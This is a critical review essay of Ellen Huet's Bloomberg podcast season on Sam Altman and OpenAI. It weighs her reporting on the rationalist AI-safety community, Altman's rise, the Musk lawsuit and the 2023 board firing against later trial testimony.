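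Taylor's story contains no sexual misconduct, but it supports Huet's argument in one respect. People at MIRI told Taylor that speaking freely could help to destroy the world, and the anonymous woman in Huet's article was told that speaking about abuse would harm AI safety. Because Taylor reported the same pressure in 2021, in a dispute about something else, her account makes it more believable that someone would use the mission to keep a colleague quiet.

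The Zizians have since become far better known than anyone else in that dispute. They formed around the blogger Ziz LaSota and broke with the wider community over what they saw as its corruption. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and several others during a masked protest against MIRI and CFAR. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes a cultlike group linked to six deaths, whose alleged leader is representing herself against federal gun charges.

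In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged a woman linked to the group with murdering her parents on 31 December 2022. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the district attorney acknowledged there was still no "smoking gun". Even if prosecutors prove the charge, the crimes of a group that had turned against MIRI and CFAR would be poor evidence of how those organisations treated women who complained.

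### Heaven, hell and a church for atheists

Huet's article presents the rationalists in religious terms, using the phrase "church for atheists" and describing an unspoken sense of being the chosen people. Taylor recalled that her team at MIRI thought "we might make God". The podcast develops the comparison in *OpenAI Part 3* (2024), an episode called "Heaven and Hell".

Huet again relies on Yuan's account to describe the fear of human extinction, the equivalent of hell in this worldview. Yuan came to the idea through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and he expected that by retirement age he would either be dead or live in a world where money meant nothing. He compares the belief to a black hole because the closer he got to it, the less everything else mattered. He took jobs at AI safety organisations, and at events he and others, whom Huet calls evangelists, would spend hours persuading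 people that everyone might die.

Altman promises "abundance", a heaven in which AI has ended poverty. Huet contrasts this with the life of his sister Annie, who had no stable home and had moved twenty-two times in a year. Huet notes that those who expect catastrophe and those who expect abundance both believe they are living through the most important period in history and have a special part in it. Yuan describes a "very boyish desire to be a hero", and the appeal of becoming one simply by being clever.

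Emily Bender, a computational linguist, argues in the episode that talk of extinction diverts effort from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance. She adds that it works as advertising, because a system that could destroy the world must be very powerful. But she thinks the believers are sincere. Patrick House, a neuroscientist who wrote short stories for OpenAI on contract in 2019, is more suspicious. He says that giving people an "apocalypse myth" and telling them they are averting the end times is a well-tried way to make them work hard. He doesn't know whether OpenAI ever used his stories.

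The episode gives a vivid account of how the belief feels from inside, and it is fair to Yuan, but it is much weaker on whether the belief is true. Its main witness has left the movement, its main expert thinks the danger is a fantasy, and its most prominent believer, Dario Amodei, appears only in clips from other people's podcasts. Listeners learn why a young man might want AI to be dangerous, but hear very little of the argument that it is. Wanting to be a hero can lead someone to a true belief as easily as to a false one. Yuan is a source for both the article and the podcast, so the podcast doesn't independently confirm the article's account.

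Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, made a similar comparison in August 2025, in an article that treated the belief that superintelligent AI is coming as a kind of technological religion. Zack Davis, a rationalist who had talked to Metz at length, objected in a letter he later published. He wrote that if religious longing explained the movement, the futurist Ray Kurzweil should have founded it, because Kurzweil's books promise immortality and transcendence much more openly. Davis argued that Yudkowsky's essays won people over because they taught a way of reasoning that engineers found credible.

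That reasoning centres on the idea that a person can give a probability to something that has never happened, as a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of sun, and can be judged on how such estimates turn out. Davis wrote that rationalists put AI in the same category as asteroid strikes and global warming. He accepted that the movement's sociology was a legitimate subject, and admitted that at seventeen he had compared dreams of a technological paradise to religious stories of salvation. Metz replied that Davis had explained his position well, and that other people's positions deserved a place too.

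Davis is right that the comparison doesn't refute anything, and probably right that it doesn't explain why engineers in particular were convinced. It better describes how people behaved once they were convinced, with their long sessions of persuasion, contempt for outsiders and lost friends. But it fits poorly with Huet's causal argument, because the more the rationalists resemble a church, the more their failures look like those of churches in general, and the less fear of AI is needed to explain them.

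### Fear of AI outside the subculture

In 2024 Huet warned podcast listeners that fears of AI catastrophe might sound ridiculous. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies and of some governments were voicing similar fears in public. The podcast included an early sign of that change, a British survey in which the share of people who saw AI as a top possible cause of human extinction more than doubled in the year after ChatGPT's release.

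Fear of AI catastrophe has spread, so Huet's portrait of it is now dated. A person can worry about extinction without having read Yudkowsky or set foot in a Berkeley group house, so the worry no longer marks someone as a member of an odd sect. The spread of the fear doesn't prove it right, and it doesn't change what Joseph's peers told her or whether they should have said it.

One way to test Huet's explanation is to look at where people excuse abuse. If fear of extinction is enough to make them do so, people who share that fear in large companies and government offices should excuse abuse too, even though they have personnel departments and mostly go home to people in other lines of work. The closeness of the community is the better explanation if this happens mainly where colleagues are also housemates, lovers and funders.

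## The OpenAI Story, a podcast about Sam Altman

Huet's podcast season about OpenAI came out in five parts between 6 and 27 June 2024. She spent months talking to people who know Sam Altman, including major investors, his mentors and his sister, according to Bloomberg's *New Details About Sam Altman’s Past and What They Mean for OpenAI*. Huet's Bloomberg colleagues Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary contributed reporting.

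Throughout the season, Huet asks whether the public should trust Altman with a technology that could become extremely powerful. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, an interviewer had asked Altman why people should trust him, and he answered, "You shouldn't." He added that nobody should trust a single company, and certainly not a single person, with such technology, as Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024) recounts.

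Altman appears only in recordings of talks and of interviews with other people. OpenAI responded to Huet on two points but did not answer a list of questions about the final episode. Altman's mother sent a statement on behalf of the family.

### Altman's rise through powerful allies

*OpenAI Part 1* (2024) begins with Altman's gift for forming close bonds with powerful people, who then lent him money and influence. The most important was Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, which funds and advises new technology companies. Altman joined its first group of founders at nineteen. Graham later wrote that within three minutes of meeting Altman, he thought Bill Gates must have been like this at the same age.

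Huet described what followed in an interview for Zitron's *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (2024). When Graham got the chance to buy 4 per cent of the payments company Stripe for $30,000, he split it with Altman. The $15,000 Altman put in became one of his best investments. In 2014 Graham made Altman, then 28, president of Y Combinator. The investor Peter Thiel gave Altman millions of dollars to invest, Elon Musk pledged most of OpenAI's first funding, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later supplied far more.

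Someone who knew Altman when he was younger told Huet that his superpower was working out who could best help him and then charming them. Ed Zitron, a harsh critic of the AI industry, took Altman's career as proof that he sells things he can't build. Huet disagreed, calling him "incredibly smart" and pointing out that being good at relationships helps anyone building a large company. Keach Hagey, who wrote the 2025 biography *The Optimist*, describes him similarly in *Silicon Valley Kingmaker*. Altman's first company, the location-sharing app Loopt, was not a commercial success, but he learned from it that he was better at investing and spotting trends than at coding.

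None of this amounts to wrongdoing. Huet's account of how Altman left Y Combinator is more damaging. She reports that colleagues there thought he had taken on too much and put his own interests first. According to one unnamed source, Graham had lost confidence in him and flew in from Britain to ask him to step down. Graham had written publicly in May 2024 that nobody fired Altman, and that he and his partners only wanted him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. In both accounts Altman gave up the job at Graham's prompting, but they differ on whether Graham still trusted him.

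### Openness, profit and the break with Musk

In *OpenAI Part 2* (2024), Huet accuses OpenAI of breaking two founding promises, to share its technology openly and to remain a nonprofit. When the company started in 2015, Altman told a journalist that its work would be open source, so anyone could use and change the code. A few months later Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, wrote in an internal email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was fine not to share the science, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

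Huet concludes that OpenAI kept up an appearance of openness because it helped with hiring. The company replied that its mission had stayed the same but its tactics had needed to change. Sutskever's email is the strongest document in the season, because a founder wrote it at the time and it contradicts what the company was telling the public. It records Sutskever's view, though, and doesn't by itself show what Altman intended.

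OpenAI moved away from nonprofit status by setting up a for-profit company under the control of the nonprofit's board, with a cap on investors' returns. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Altman said the change came after OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, told Huet it was naive to assume that a company must be corrupt because it makes money.

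Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 after a struggle for control. Huet relied on OpenAI's account, in which Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold a majority of the shares and move OpenAI under Tesla. Musk later sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying a charity, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

OpenAI's witnesses supported its account of the break. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk demanded complete control of a planned for-profit subsidiary. Musk said he would need it only at first but refused to sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, said Musk's demand "just felt aggressive".

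It is harder to settle whether Altman broke a promise to Musk. Musk testified that he knew about early plans for a for-profit company but that Altman assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Sutskever said there had never been such a promise. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports two messages from Altman that gave Musk some support. In 2017, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In 2022, when Musk called Microsoft's plans to invest more a "bait and switch", Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and pointed out that OpenAI had offered Musk shares.

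On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) noted. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the ruling a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. Altman won, but the verdict did not settle whether he had been dishonest, so for Huet's purposes the sworn testimony matters much more than the result.

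### Altman on the dangers of AI

Part 3, best known for its portrait of people who expect AI to bring doom or utopia, also contains two charges against Altman. In one, Huet says that when Dario Amodei and six colleagues left to found Anthropic, their exit suggested they didn't trust Altman to do the right thing. Her evidence is a recording in which Amodei says AI needs an organisation that takes safety seriously "top to bottom". He doesn't mention Altman in the clip, and Huet admits she is reading between the lines.

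The other charge is that Altman changes what he says about risk to suit his audience. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Around the same time he told the New Yorker that he had stockpiled guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land he could flee to in Big Sur, on the California coast. He later told another reporter that he did this for fun. By 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success, he was describing AI as a huge social change that would be good overall.

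Huet acknowledges that Altman may have changed his mind, but adds that people privately complained that he talks out of both sides of his mouth. A shift over eight years is weak evidence of deceit, especially as he learned a lot about the technology in that time. He also kept giving warnings. Part 2 includes a clip from his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he says that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

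### Basic income and Altman's sister

Altman expects AI to destroy many jobs and proposes universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, as the remedy. In 2016, at Y Combinator, he started a study that eventually paid a thousand people $1,000 a month. He also co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to identify them, partly so that it could one day distribute such payments. In *OpenAI Part 4* (2024), Huet observes that Altman is offering to use systems he would oversee to fix a problem his own company may cause.

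The episode returns to Altman's sister Annie, whose homelessness Huet had contrasted in Part 3 with his promises. Annie says her family sometimes gave her money, but with conditions that made her nervous. She forwarded Huet an email in which Altman offered to pay her rent and medical costs if she shared her bank statements and let him and their mother sit in on some of her therapy sessions. In 2022 he offered to buy a house for her to live in. She turned it down because the house would not be in her name and she saw the offer as another attempt to control her.

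In a statement, their mother says that the family loves Annie, has offered her money and help over the years and still does, and has found it extremely difficult to support her without enabling self-destructive behaviour. Huet admits she doubted some unrelated things Annie said, but she checked emails and documents, visited places where Annie had lived and met people who had lived with her. Altman himself confirmed the main point when he emailed Annie to apologise, the day before New York magazine published an article that mentioned her. He wrote that he should have kept sending her money without conditions.

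The conditions are well established, but they don't show that Altman is insincere about basic income. Someone can want the state to pay every citizen unconditionally and still worry about how a particular relative will cope. The episode is more persuasive about power. Annie objected that her brother would decide the terms of his help, and Huet has the same worry about an income system that Altman controls.

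She later sued him over separate allegations, which he and the rest of the family deny. The argument in Part 4 does not depend on those allegations.

### The firing and the return

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, Altman joined a video call and learned that four of OpenAI's six directors had voted to fire him. The four included Sutskever, the AI researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They had left out Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and Altman's closest ally, and warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand, because they feared Altman would outmanoeuvre them. Their public statement said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

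*OpenAI Part 5* (2024) covers the next five days. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Altman and any employee who wanted to join them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, as Good Morning America also reported. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. By Tuesday night, Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were off the board.

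Huet traces the firing to a paper Toner co-wrote that October, which presented Anthropic as more cautious than OpenAI. Altman was upset and began lobbying directors one at a time to remove her. An unnamed source told Huet that Altman claimed another director had said Toner had to go, when that director was on her side. OpenAI responded that this account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection.

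Toner made the same charge publicly in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board, and that after years of similar behaviour all four had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them. The unnamed source may have got the story from Toner, so the two accounts may not be independent.

Huet quotes the interview at length but leaves out two of Toner's most specific complaints. According to Zitron's summary, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Both would have strengthened the episode. Huet instead tells listeners that they may never know exactly what the board meant by "not consistently candid". The episode also cites Geoffrey Irving, a former employee who tweeted that Altman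 had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions. Irving did not respond when Huet's team asked for details. McCauley and Toner said in a joint statement that deception and manipulation should be unacceptable. The actress Scarlett Johansson complained that OpenAI released a ChatGPT voice very similar to hers after she had turned down Altman's request to use her own.

Huet herself concludes that Altman is "slippery" and that listeners can't be sure he means what he says. The main example is that he repeatedly said the board could fire him and that this was important. Another is that he said in 2023 that people deserved as much time as they wanted to ask him questions. At Davos a few months later, when an interviewer asked a colleague about the firing, Altman interrupted to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on a "soap opera".

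Anyone can check these recordings, which makes them better evidence than the anonymous complaints. They show Altman avoiding questions, which is a lesser fault than lying. The promise about the board is harder to judge, because the directors did fire him and then agreed to take him back. Altman had conceded part of this before the season came out. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyers confronted him at the trial with a March 2024 podcast interview in which he said the board's legal power to fire him hadn't quite worked "in practice" and called this a governance failure.

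Huet may have been too generous to Altman on one point. Part 5 accepts that he owned no shares in OpenAI and treats his lack of interest in the money as partly sincere. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman at the trial of misleading the Senate in 2023, when he said he had no equity but did not mention an indirect interest.

### AI safety or candour

In 2023 many people guessed that Sutskever had seen some alarming new AI and tried to stop it. Huet doesn't endorse that guess, but suggests that he may have acted because of his beliefs about AI safety. Ghaffary says in the same episode that Sutskever's full motive is still unknown.

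The law firm WilmerHale had already investigated the firing, under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, a breakdown in trust led to the firing, and the old board's statement accurately described its reasons. The directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, the summary said. WilmerHale found that they had broad discretion to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

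The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. In Part 5, Metz says it cleared him of wrongdoing, without that qualification, which overstates the finding. A board can decide that it doesn't have to fire someone for dishonesty, and the published findings do not address whether Altman told the directors the truth. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because the full report remains private.

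The 2026 trial filled in much of what was missing. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying." His 52-page document also accused Altman of pitting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever had talked about removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who appears in Part 5 only as the interim chief executive. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

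This changes the order of events in Part 5. Sutskever's doubts long predated Toner's paper, and Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The quarrel over the paper now looks like the last in a series of disputes. Huet did say the quarrel was part of a bigger pattern, but the episode gives it most of the attention.

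In a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley also described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. All these witnesses agree on the substance, but their accounts are not fully independent, because the directors relied partly on what executives told them. Sutskever's testimony is especially hard to dismiss. He now runs a competing AI company, but he told the court he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, so he had a great deal to lose by damaging it.

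The evidence suggests that the board fired Altman over his candour and management, and no witness described a dangerous model that the board was trying to stop. But safety was part of why candour mattered so much to the directors, who couldn't oversee safety or anything else if they couldn't believe the chief executive's reports. McCauley worried that the board was losing control of the for-profit company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI with human-level abilities.

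The two issues would overlap most clearly in a claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Molo contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert on nonprofits testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But the expert was assuming that Molo's account was true, and the jury made no finding on it.

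Another witness, Rosie Campbell, had worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of very advanced AI. She was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced, and she left after the company dissolved her team in late 2024. Her testimony is about the consequences of Altman's return and does not explain why the board fired him.

### The case for Altman

Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. He said there had been misunderstandings and that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to Wang. His best evidence is how OpenAI's employees reacted. Almost all of them were prepared to leave unless he came back, and hardly anyone came to the meeting Sutskever called that Sunday. Many had worked with Altman for years, while most of the directors who fired him did not work at the company.

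The directors also handled the firing badly. They publicly accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, even to the staff whose jobs they were putting at risk. Hoffman, who had left the board earlier that year, said competent directors would have wanted to hear Brockman's objections instead of excluding him. He also complained that three of the four had little board experience. Huet points out that some had served on other boards, and Hoffman then said he meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

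Altman denies engineering his return. He said at Davos that he had started thinking about what to do next, and considered coming back only when some directors called him the next morning. Nadella denied demanding his reinstatement and said Microsoft had wanted to stabilise OpenAI. The company was in real danger, and Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

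Huet gives two reasons to discount the letter. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that could have made many of them millionaires, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. It was also hard to refuse to sign once most colleagues had. Toner adds that people were afraid of Altman, and Huet told Zitron that some sources with complaints thought it too risky to go public. Nobody knows how many employees signed for these reasons, and the reasons aren't enough to dismiss the support of nearly the whole staff.

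But the letter mainly attacked the board. It said the directors had proved themselves incapable of running OpenAI by firing Altman without an adequate explanation. An employee could agree with all of it without having an opinion on whether Altman had misled the directors. Sutskever later testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, and he did not withdraw his charge that Altman had lied.
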